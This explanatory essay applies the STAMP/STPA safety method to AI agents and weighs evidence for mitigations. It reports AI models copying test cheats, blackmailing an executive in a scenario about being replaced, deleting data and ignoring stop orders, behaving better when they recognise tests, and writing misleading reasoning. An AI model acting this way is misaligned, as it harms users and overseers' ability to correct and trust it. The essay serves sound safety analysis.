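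The effects of a warning were just as hard to predict. After an honest agent posted a message in the team's chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat. With the same warning, 82% copied it if the record showed that the system had already accepted the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one programming problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

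Vaid thinks that the agents may have treated acceptance as permission, or that the record may just have shown them a method that worked. Acceptance made copying much more common, which suggests permission, but many agents also copied cheats labeled "rejected", which fits the second explanation. An engineer with a design specification could look up which signal the system responds to. Without one, Vaid needed thousands of trials to separate the two explanations even partly.

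The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of behavior in a commercial product, but they are good evidence that tests of an agent working alone may not predict how it will behave in a team.

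### Training on a few examples

An integrator that fine-tunes an AI model changes its weights, which can affect its behavior well beyond the subject of the new examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered this by accident, when AI models they had trained on insecure code also misbehaved in answers unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

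*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that different methods of fine-tuning can cause misbehaviour in AI models of many families and sizes. The kind of misbehaviour depends on the training examples. Training on insecure code tends to make a model seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice leads it to give directly harmful recommendations.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment that illustrates what it means to specify a system by examples. Researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and an AI model trained on that version showed little of the broader misbehaviour. An engineer who inspected only the code would have found no difference between the two training sets, because what the model learned depended on the purpose that the surrounding text implied.

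The integrator could easily miss the damage. If it fine-tunes an AI model to write code, it will naturally test the code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misbehaviour varies from one test question to another, so even broader tests may not be enough. These experiments mostly used deliberately bad data, so they do not show how often a company's ordinary data has similar effects.

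Researchers can predict some of this. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to broad misbehaviour. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an AI model that had not been fine-tuned produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. Both findings link an internal cause to a predictable effect, which is part of what a design specification would provide. They do not yet amount to an explanation, and the reason narrow training has such broad effects is still contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

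### Surprises in ordinary software and in people

Kroll and colleagues, who raised the question about STAMP, doubt that AI is an exception. They argue that the belief that machine learning is wholly new has led many engineers to abandon the usual practice of writing requirements. They write that when engineers poorly understand a complex system, "unexpected behavior is just a specific kind of surprise", and older technology has often surprised engineers too. On one Space Shuttle mission, a crack made a diode in a sensor circuit act as a capacitor, and the control modules each interpreted the sensors differently. In 2024, a badly formatted update to a security program stopped computers around the world.

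A specification also doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the whole system. Rushby's simplified autopilot had seven states, but many real systems have too many for a program to explore. Engineers test those systems by sampling, so the $3/n$ limit applies there too. Large technology companies nonetheless run complex, constantly changing software very reliably. Kroll and colleagues attribute this partly to rules the companies set in advance, such as delaying new features once failures exceed a limit.

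People are an even better comparison, since nobody has a design specification for a pilot. STAMP has always included human controllers, and Boeing had to learn about pilots by testing some of them in a simulator, much as a developer learns about an AI model by testing it. Like people, Vaid's agents are more likely to break a rule after seeing others do so.

The predictability of AI models, then, differs only in degree from that of ordinary software and people. All three can do things that nobody specified, and testing can never cover every case. But two practical differences are large. First, airlines have many decades of experience with pilots, while a developer may replace an AI model before its customers have gained much experience of it. Second, pilots differ from one another, so others may not share one pilot's odd reaction. All copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a wrong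 assumption about one may be wrong about all of them at once.

The other difference is that the side effects of a repair are harder to find in an AI model. After finding the trap in the autopilot, Rushby could change a rule, run the search again and see exactly what else the change had affected. That is how he caught the flaw in the first repair. A developer that trains an AI model to stop one kind of misbehaviour has no equivalent search, and the fine-tuning experiments show that training on one subject can alter behaviour on others. The developer can only test again and hope that the tests cover whatever the repair changed.

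In answer to Kroll and colleagues' question, the theory can accommodate a controlled process without a specification, because it already covers people, who have never had one. Analysts using STPA would need to record the conditions under which somebody has observed a machine's response, rather than read that response from its design, and treat the response as unknown under any other conditions.

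## A controlled system that makes decisions and can recognise tests

A machine's test results are useful only if it would respond the same way outside the test. Engineers rarely worry about this with a valve, because inspecting a valve does not change how it closes. An AI agent, however, may detect signs that it is being tested, and it also makes its own decisions between human instructions.

### Two control loops

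An agent is the controlled process in one control loop and the controller in a second loop below it. In the upper loop, the developer, integrator and operator control the agent through training, instructions, permissions and orders to stop, and the agent's messages give them feedback. In the lower loop, the agent controls files, accounts and tools through edits and commands, and the results of those commands give it feedback.

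*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dual role. A refinery shift supervisor also stands between a manager and the equipment, but the manager can look at the gauges too. In many AI products, the operator has no direct feedback from the files unless they add it, for example through a database log that somebody reads. Without it, the operator learns about the files mainly from the agent they are trying to control. Lemkin was in this position when Replit's agent told him that his data was gone.

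When an agent disobeys, the people at the top may also misread the reason. Barrett and colleagues consider an agent that has its own goals and obeys only commands that do not interfere with them. They also consider an agent that refuses a command because it correctly sees that obeying would break a safety constraint. In both cases the operator sees only that the command had no effect.

An operator depends more on its process model when the agent acts quickly. Barrett and colleagues point out that if an agent acts faster than a person can respond, the person has to predict what it will do. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so only the decisions people had made beforehand were useful. Some agent decisions are hard to predict. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading AI models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as autonomous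 agents in test scenarios. Because these are case studies, they are evidence that such decisions happen, but not of how often.

### The context window as a process model

An AI model's context window is the text it can draw on at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its commands. In the lower loop, this text makes up much of the agent's process model. The agent has general knowledge from training, such as how databases behave, but it learns from the context which database it is connected to and what the user has forbidden. Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model by its training alone, which leaves out the part that changes during a task.

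The context can be false, as it was when Anthropic told Claude in prompts that it had no internet access. It can also be stale. If an agent reads a price list at nine o'clock and somebody changes the prices at ten, the agent may still quote the old ones at eleven, because nothing has caused it to reread the list. And the context can be incomplete after the software shortens the record of a long task, a step called compaction.

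In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how she had lost part of her inbox because of compaction. She had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction in the process. It started deleting emails and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer that hosted it.

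Only a sentence in the agent's context enforced Yue's safety constraint, and she had no feedback showing that the sentence was gone. What she had learned from the practice inbox was accurate, but that inbox was too small to cause compaction. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Her question had put the instruction back into its context, so the reply is not evidence that the agent had it while deleting.

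Unlike a thermostat, a context window can hold old and new statements at the same time. Investigators can read an agent's context word for word, but finding a fact there does not prove that it affected the agent's actions. In AISI's replay experiment, Mythos 5 continued its attack with up to 16 true clarifications in its context.

### Evaluation awareness

In the upper loop, developers form their process model of an AI model largely by testing it, so evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested, is a fault in the measuring channel. According to Leveson, no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

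At least one earlier machine could recognise a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an emissions test, and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software deliberately, so it contained instructions that investigators could find. An AI model, however, can learn the signs of a test from its training without anyone writing evaluation awareness into it.

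Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked AI models to judge which was which. Given a random test and a random real case, the best AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both people and AI models did better on agent tasks than on chats. However, the researchers asked the AI models to make this judgement, and an AI model that can make it when asked may not think about it while working, or may not act on it.

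Other experiments from 2025 suggest that AI models do behave differently when they think they are being tested. In the earlier edition of the study by Lynch and colleagues, an agent handling a company's email discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because whatever led the model to its conclusion may also have affected whether it blackmailed him.

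Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the AI model misbehaved more often in some scenarios, which is causal evidence that recognising a test can affect its behaviour. In early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The AI model had mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the AI model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes AI models' recognition of tests as a general trend that makes testing before release less reliable.

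In these cases, recognising a test went with better behaviour, but in hacking exercises it may go with worse. When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's attack as a simulation, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the rate of harmful actions, roughly 30%, may overstate how often they would act harmfully against a real target. The rate may also be about right, because Mythos 5 had written the same thing about real systems. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

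A little algebra shows how much this can distort a measurement. Suppose an AI model misbehaves at rate $q$ when it takes a situation to be real and at rate $q'$ when it takes it to be a test, and that it recognises a share $a$ of tests. Testers will then measure

$$(1-a)\,q + a\,q'.$$

With Opus 4's figures of 55.1% and 6.5%, testers would measure about 41% if the AI model recognised three tests in ten, and about 11% if it recognised nine in ten. The model could behave identically in real use in both cases. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 11% more precise but no closer to 55.1%, so this is not a sampling error.

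Testers also can't correct for the error without knowing $a$. Counting the transcripts in which an AI model mentions a test gives a rough minimum for $a$, because the model may recognise other tests without mentioning them. Researchers can look for silent recognition in the model's internal activity, but their tools are imperfect.

### Reasoning and self-reports as feedback

If an AI model's behaviour in tests may be unrepresentative, a developer can also read the reasoning the model writes while working, or question the model afterwards. Both are additional sensors, and the evidence on their accuracy is mixed.

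*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. On a long task it is more likely to need written notes, so its reasoning may reveal more.

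In the hacking incidents, which involved long tasks, Mythos 5 wrote plenty of reasoning, but it was misleading. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 several times responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real. A monitor searching for an intention to harm real people would find none in that remark. Anthropic still relies mainly on written reasoning to investigate such incidents, but warns that AI models do not always write down everything they are thinking.

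When questioned later, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see its reply. The internal research model from the same set of incidents acknowledged, when questioned, that its reasoning had been biased. An investigator who had interviewed only one of the two would have misjudged how candid the other was. A model's answers to general questions about right and wrong are not much more reliable. Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business.

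Self-reports do carry some information about an AI model's internal state. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern of internal activity for a particular concept into an AI model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. He could check the answer because he had chosen the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, which is too unreliable for a safety-critical sensor such as a pressure gauge in a chemical plant.

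Developers can also damage these sensors. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, an AI model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raises this problem in *Anthropic Risk Report*, under a heading about exposing Claude's reasoning to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic combines evidence of this kind into an overall judgment every few months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers, among other things, the risk that its AI models act against their users or the company in high-stakes situations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of the recent hacking incidents.

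The argument includes the claims that the AI models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that severe misalignment across most situations, undetected by Anthropic, is very unlikely. The second claim rests partly on experience with earlier AI models and partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment, so it has the same weaknesses as testing. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is another self-report.

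METR had already reviewed two earlier reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because their abilities were limited, but thought that evaluation awareness made some of Anthropic's conclusions overconfident. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed with the risk rating but suspected that some misbehaviour had gone undetected. It asked for deeper study of evaluation awareness and of reasoning that hides an AI model's intentions.

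The third review was the most critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess, which was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the AI models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

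They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This criticism is more serious than disagreement with the rating would have been. People learn nothing from a gauge that would read "low" at any pressure, even if the pressure is low. METR's reason for agreeing with the rating will also weaken over time, as AISI's judgment about internet access did, because each new AI model is likely to be more capable.

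METR's doubts also come from a limited review. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they may have missed better evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

### Don't people do the same?

Someone who uses STAMP might reply that none of this is new, because human operators also make decisions, forget instructions, give flattering accounts of what they did, and behave better when an inspector is present. A 2014 study by Srigley, Furness and colleagues used electronic counters on hand-rub dispensers in a Canadian hospital and found that staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor could see them. A hospital that relied on its auditors would have had a process model that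 greatly overstated how often staff cleaned their hands.

Barrett and colleagues make the positive case, arguing that people and AI models have a good deal in common. Both are "grown", are hard to see into, and may understand their situation and deceive. A chief executive controls an organisation that collectively knows far more than any one person, which is some evidence that a less capable controller can manage a more capable process. They also list six ways a controller's process model of an AI model can be wrong, most of which match something that happened in 2025 or 2026.

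| What the controller wrongly believes | A matching case |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded what the developer wanted | OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings, which probably rewarded flattery |
| The AI model learned the goal that training rewarded | No clear case, as the cause of Mythos 5's behaviour is unknown |
| Good behaviour in tests was sincere | No proven case; Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its own four incidents |
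| The AI model is less capable than it really is | AISI's outdated judgment about internet access |
| The AI model is more capable than it really is | Lemkin's reliance on the agent's statement about rollback |
| Conditions in use are like those in training | Vaid's agents, which rarely cheated alone but often copied a teammate |

The objection is right that STAMP can represent these errors. An analyst can write "the operator believed the agent still had its instruction" as easily as "the pilot believed that altitude capture was still armed". The objection is less convincing about how controllers correct such errors, because the ways managers check on people do not yet work as well for AI models.

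Hospital managers, for example, can guess which way an audit is biased, since staff have an obvious reason to wash their hands more while someone is watching. Tests of AI models have been biased in both directions. Leveson also counts self-interest as a control, and pilots have a stake in safety because they are on board the aircraft. Nobody has shown that an AI agent has a comparable stake. Barrett and colleagues themselves think AI models may differ in kind from people in their speed, the pressure training puts on them, and how widely they could deceive.

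That pressure also affects the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a company reports a good result on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the AI model to do well on that test. Pilots also prepare for their check flights, but they go through far fewer graded attempts than an AI model does. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Anthropic likewise says that building tests that represent how an AI model behaves in use is an open research problem.

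### Systems that may not be controllable

Barrett and colleagues apply their framework to only one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI model, and leave AI controllers and interactions between several agents for later work. Their analysis covers the upper loop of the diagram but not the lower one. They do not compare STPA with other methods, and their worked example, an agent that searches chat messages for bomb threats on behalf of an intelligence agency, is hypothetical.

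Their largest doubt concerns AI systems much more capable than people. If such a system cannot be controlled, nobody can build an effective control structure for it, and it is unclear what drawing one would achieve. They answer that trying to draw one might still help designers see that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it.

This would work if the problem were visible on the drawing, such as a missing arrow from the operator to the agent. But a designer can always draw an arrow labelled "shut down", whether or not the system will obey the command. Yue, for example, could send such a command from her phone. Designers would have to test a more capable system to find out whether it would obey, and it might recognise the test.

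## Ways to prevent mismatch and the evidence for them

Firms can reduce the harm from wrong process models without first settling whether a much more capable AI system could be controlled. Engineers in other industries write down their assumptions, build limits that hold even when someone is wrong, approve complete configurations, and investigate accidents with their suppliers. These practices also suit AI products, though each can fail in a different way.

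### A register of assumptions

A register of assumptions lists what must stay true for a product to be safe. Several firms can share one, which helps when one firm relies on something only another can see, or when one part of a system changes and the rest does not. Leveson pairs assumptions with leading indicators, which are signs that an assumption is weakening before an accident proves it false. Each entry also needs an owner who watches for the sign, and a response agreed in advance. Part of a register for a car rental firm's booking agent might look like this:

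| Assumption | Owner | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's token cannot delete a database | Operator's head of engineering | A monthly trial deletion, on a test copy with an identical token, succeeds | Revoke the token |
| The AI model asks before it deletes a customer's record | Integrator's product manager | It deletes one without asking in the daily saved tasks | Require approval outside the AI model |
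| Backups survive the loss of the database | Engineer at the hosting provider | A quarterly trial restore fails | Suspend the agent's write access |
| Staff read approval requests before accepting them | Operator's office manager | The typical approval takes under two seconds | Cut the number of requests |

A register can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed, such as PocketOS's belief that its token could only change web addresses. STPA helps somewhat, because analysts have to ask what each controller would need to believe for its action to be safe.

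An outage at Google in 2021 shows why someone should be responsible for monitoring each warning sign. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less. The program received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The software delayed the change for several weeks to give people time to intervene, but nobody was told that it was pending, according to a 2024 article by Google engineers for USENIX, a computing association. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, by Holthaus, describes what appears to be the same outage and adds that no engineer was monitoring the indicators of the coming change.

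Some warning signs come from slow changes in a firm's own controls. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary but typical AI developer whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own code. In their scenario, over several months, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, and the agent makes more code changes while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, so controls that should back each other up weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the delay between an alert and a response, and the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity.

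These counts can show that a firm's controls are weakening, but not that an AI model has developed a new tendency. The first clear warning with Mythos 5 was an attack on real systems.

### Limits outside the AI model

An external limit does not correct anyone's process model, but it stops the error from causing damage. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), assessments of machine learning harms generally focus on the AI model and overlook the controllers around it, such as safeguards, monitoring and human oversight.

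*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a privacy breach that needs no attacker and no broken part. A calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. Its user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment.

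Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to anticipate this. They list the people the agent affects, ask what each of them values, turn those values into losses, and work out what behaviour could cause each loss. For example, the user values privacy, so notification emails must contain only essential details. The user's colleagues value prompt notice, so the agent must tell all attendees whenever it changes an event. The method is lighter than full STPA because it goes from losses to requirements without a control structure.

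An AI model might not follow such requirements, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite them as rules that a separate program can check. Under these rules, the details of an event are private from anyone not attending it, anything the agent derives from private information is also private, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient. The program intercepts each tool call before it runs and applies four kinds of rule.

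| Kind of rule | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| Blocklist: always refuse | Private data must not flow into an email |
| Mustlist: always require | One email goes to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist: permit without asking | The first notice after a change needs no confirmation |
| Confirmation: ask the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

They described this design in Alloy, a language for checking designs, and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks when the rules were left out but none when they were included, and the rules still let the agent reschedule events and notify people. Like Rushby's analysis of the autopilot, this result applies to a description of the system, not a working one. They left building the program that intercepts a real agent's calls to future work.

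The design depends on labels. The checking program can identify the appointment as private only from the calendar's label, so if the label is wrong, the program will let the email through. In STAMP's terms, the labels are part of the checking program's process model. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to supply labels, but concede that in an open market somebody would also have to establish which labels to trust. A token without delete permission does not depend on labels, but it cannot distinguish a private appointment from a public one.

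They also restrict the approach to agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. They want users to confirm only the decisions that could cause a loss, since people who get too many confirmation requests stop reading them.

An agent can still do harm within its limits. The car rental firm can't block cancellations altogether, but it could cap them at 20 an hour and have a person approve any beyond that. The agent might still cancel the wrong booking, but it could not cancel all of them before anyone noticed.

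### Approving the whole configuration

A firm can help prevent mismatch by approving a specific configuration for a task, rather than a product name such as "Claude" or "GPT". A configuration is everything that affects how the product behaves: the version of the AI model, its effort setting, the system prompt, the tools, the permissions, the filters and the monitoring. This addresses asynchronous evolution, because a change to any part reopens the approval. Such a rule would have made it harder for Boeing to rely on the record of a different version of MCAS on a military tanker.

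Monitoring is included here because of what Carlucci and colleagues call "model swap discontinuity". When a firm upgrades an AI model, the agent's behaviour changes, but the monitors still have the settings that suited the old model. This gap appears suddenly, unlike the gradual weakening of controls.

Retesting everything after every change would be too expensive for most firms, but a register of assumptions can help them choose which tests to repeat. If the car rental firm changes its AI model, it should check again that the agent asks before deleting a record, but it has no reason to repeat the trial restore of its backups. But the length of a change is a poor guide to how much testing it needs, as the effect of one added sentence in Vaid's experiments showed.

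The integrator also can't approve changes that are hidden from it. Even if it requests a fixed version of an AI model, the developer can change the software that serves the model, so the configuration the integrator approved may no longer exist. A team that edits its system prompt every week will also be tempted to treat approval as a formality.

### Investigating accidents together

After the PocketOS deletion, the evidence was spread across four companies. PocketOS had the project rules and the agent's messages, Railway had the command and the token's permissions, and Cursor and Anthropic knew how their own parts worked. A joint investigation would put this evidence on one timeline, expose mismatches that no firm can see alone, and let each firm correct its process model of the others. UK AISI, for instance, lacked details of Mythos 5's training that Anthropic had.

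Such an investigation depends on records that the firms start keeping before the accident. Kroll and colleagues recommend traceability, which means being able to trace a system's behaviour back to the requirements and decisions behind it. Aircraft and ships carry recorders, and checklists on large construction sites record each change so that contractors in other trades hear of it. Software tools save every version of the code automatically, but engineers record only haphazardly, if at all, why they changed a requirement. For an AI product, the firms would need to know which configuration was running and who had approved each command, and to use a shared identifier for each request so that they could match their logs.

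An earlier STPA would also save investigators time. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, points out that investigators using CAST could start from the STPA's control structure and list of unsafe control actions.

The obstacles are mostly legal and commercial. A firm that expects a lawsuit will be reluctant to explain its mistakes to the other side, and if the customer has a zero-retention agreement, the developer may have no record to share. Kroll and colleagues see a precedent in the aviation and medical schemes that protect people who report hazards, but protecting an employee from punishment doesn't protect a company from a claim for damages. The firms might also agree on an explanation that embarrasses none of them, such as a rogue agent, though an independent chair would make that harder.

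### A classroom test of STPA

There is little evidence yet on whether any of these measures reduces accidents with AI products. Researchers have studied STPA more than these measures, and a firm could use it to decide which assumptions to record and which limits to set.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. FMEA lists the ways each part can fail and what would follow. In autumn 2014, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft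 collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each, so that across the groups every method was applied to every system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and had to write safety requirements for the software.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
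| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA and took 23% more time. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, and so was the extra time STPA took. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

This is modest support for STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of a known set that somebody finds, but they had no independent list of the requirements each system needed. The three averages add up to 100%, so the measure is each method's share of everything the students wrote down. A method that prompts people to write more will do well on it even if the additions are trivial. The results also come from only nine group reports, by students with little experience of safety analysis. The wider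 range of requirement types is more encouraging, since trivial additions would be less likely to produce it.

The timings seem to contradict Leveson and Thomas, who write in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA has proved much cheaper than traditional methods. Both could be right, because the students were beginners working on small examples, whereas an FMEA of a whole aircraft must cover an enormous number of parts.

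### STPA at Google

Google has published the most about using STPA on software. According to a 2021 account quoted by Mylius, two engineers worked part-time for five months on its first pilot. They identified defects, and fixing them beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

That judgement was made after the incidents, when it was easy to see which defects mattered. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, a post on a software blog, criticises the habit of asking how many past incidents a new technique would have prevented and treating the answer as a fixed effect. It instead describes such work as improving the odds. On that reading, the pilot suggests that STPA can find defects that matter, but it doesn't show how many of the next four incidents STPA would prevent.

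A later case is better evidence because the analysts found the problem first. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes the software that puts road closures on Google Maps. Another organisation supplies a list of closed roads. The software compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the differences to the map. Suppose 25th Street is added to the list, but the command to mark it closed never reaches the map. The next list also includes the street, so the software finds no difference and doesn't resend the command. The map keeps showing the street as open for as long as the closure lasts.

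Every component here does what its designers intended. In the software's process model, the map matches the last list, and the software gets no feedback from the map to correct that model. Engineers fixed the design by adding that feedback. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) reports that the analysis took 26 engineer-hours and found seven critical flaws in a design that reviewers had already approved.

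Other analyses have taken somewhat more work. Google's engineers give a figure of "engineer-weeks" for each of the company's most complex systems, while *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis, "not exhaustive", that took about 50 hours and covered a programme for selecting AI training materials. An integrator could put this much work into STPA for any agent with access to live data.

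Finding people who can do the analysis may be harder. Two days had been too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, but when Google offered a three-day workshop, only about half of those who registered came. Holthaus writes that most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google can supply experts to help its teams, but a small integrator probably can't.

The Google reports come from people who teach or promote STPA, and they include no comparison group. Finding seven flaws in 26 hours is impressive, but another careful reviewer might have found some of them in the same time. The road closure software also has a design that engineers can read. For frontier AI, Mylius applied STPA to an imagined research agent that might steal its developer's code, and identified possible causes that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario had not made explicit. One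 was that the agent might persuade the human auditor to approve suspicious work. However, the earlier argument was only a sketch, so the comparison was unfair.

### Gaps in what developers publish

Carlucci and colleagues also used a method related to STPA to examine developers' published safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports, along with the relevant laws. They drew on these documents to describe how a typical developer controls its internal AI agents, then looked for controllers, actions and feedback missing from that description. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

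The documents were fairly detailed about technical controls such as monitoring and code review, but much vaguer about who was in charge. They named no person or team responsible for maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, or pausing and restricting an AI model. For four technical controls, including the lists of permitted commands and the sandboxes that confine agents, they didn't name who writes the rules. Somebody had the authority to expand an AI model's use before an audit, but the documents named nobody with the authority to reduce it.

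Developers may well have assigned these jobs internally, and Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders can't check whether they have. That is still a problem for an integrator, which needs to know whom to call when an assumption turns out to be wrong.

They also admit that other analysts, working from the same documents, would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods that rely on judgement, and say these methods open that judgement to inspection. This is a reasonable defence of STPA as a way to find problems, but the variation between analysts makes STPA weaker as a measurement. If a regulator receives one analysis with 20 hazards and another with 40, the difference may come from the analysts. Disagreement between firms could still be useful. If a developer and an integrator each draw the control structure and only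 one includes an approval step, they have found a mismatch before it causes an accident.

### Redescribing accidents afterwards

Critics can object that an analyst who already knows the outcome will always find someone with an inaccurate process model. STAMP encourages this because its definition of control is broad enough to cover any accident.

The objection is right about the vocabulary, since saying "there was a mismatch" explains almost nothing. But the claim that a particular mismatch caused an accident can be false, as AISI's replays suggested for Mythos 5. Nobody can rerun most accidents, so a claim about what people would have done remains a judgement.

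Predictions are a stricter test of STPA because hindsight can't influence them. Thomas and colleagues report that analysts using STPA at Google several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. But Google's analysts have written hundreds of scenarios, and with enough scenarios some will match later events by luck. Outsiders could judge the method's accuracy only if Google published how many scenarios it left unfixed and how many of those came true. Firms that deploy agents could run this test themselves by dating their analyses and comparing them with what goes wrong over the following year.

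### Mistaking an analysis for safety

Kroll and colleagues warn that safety practices can become hazards if people believe the practices have solved the problem. Documents can help an organisation think through its risks, but they can also be what the sociologist Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". A lot of irrelevant paperwork may be worse than none, because it hides risks that somebody should have noticed. In STAMP's terms, a manager who treats a finished analysis as proof of safety has formed a wrong process model from the analysis itself.

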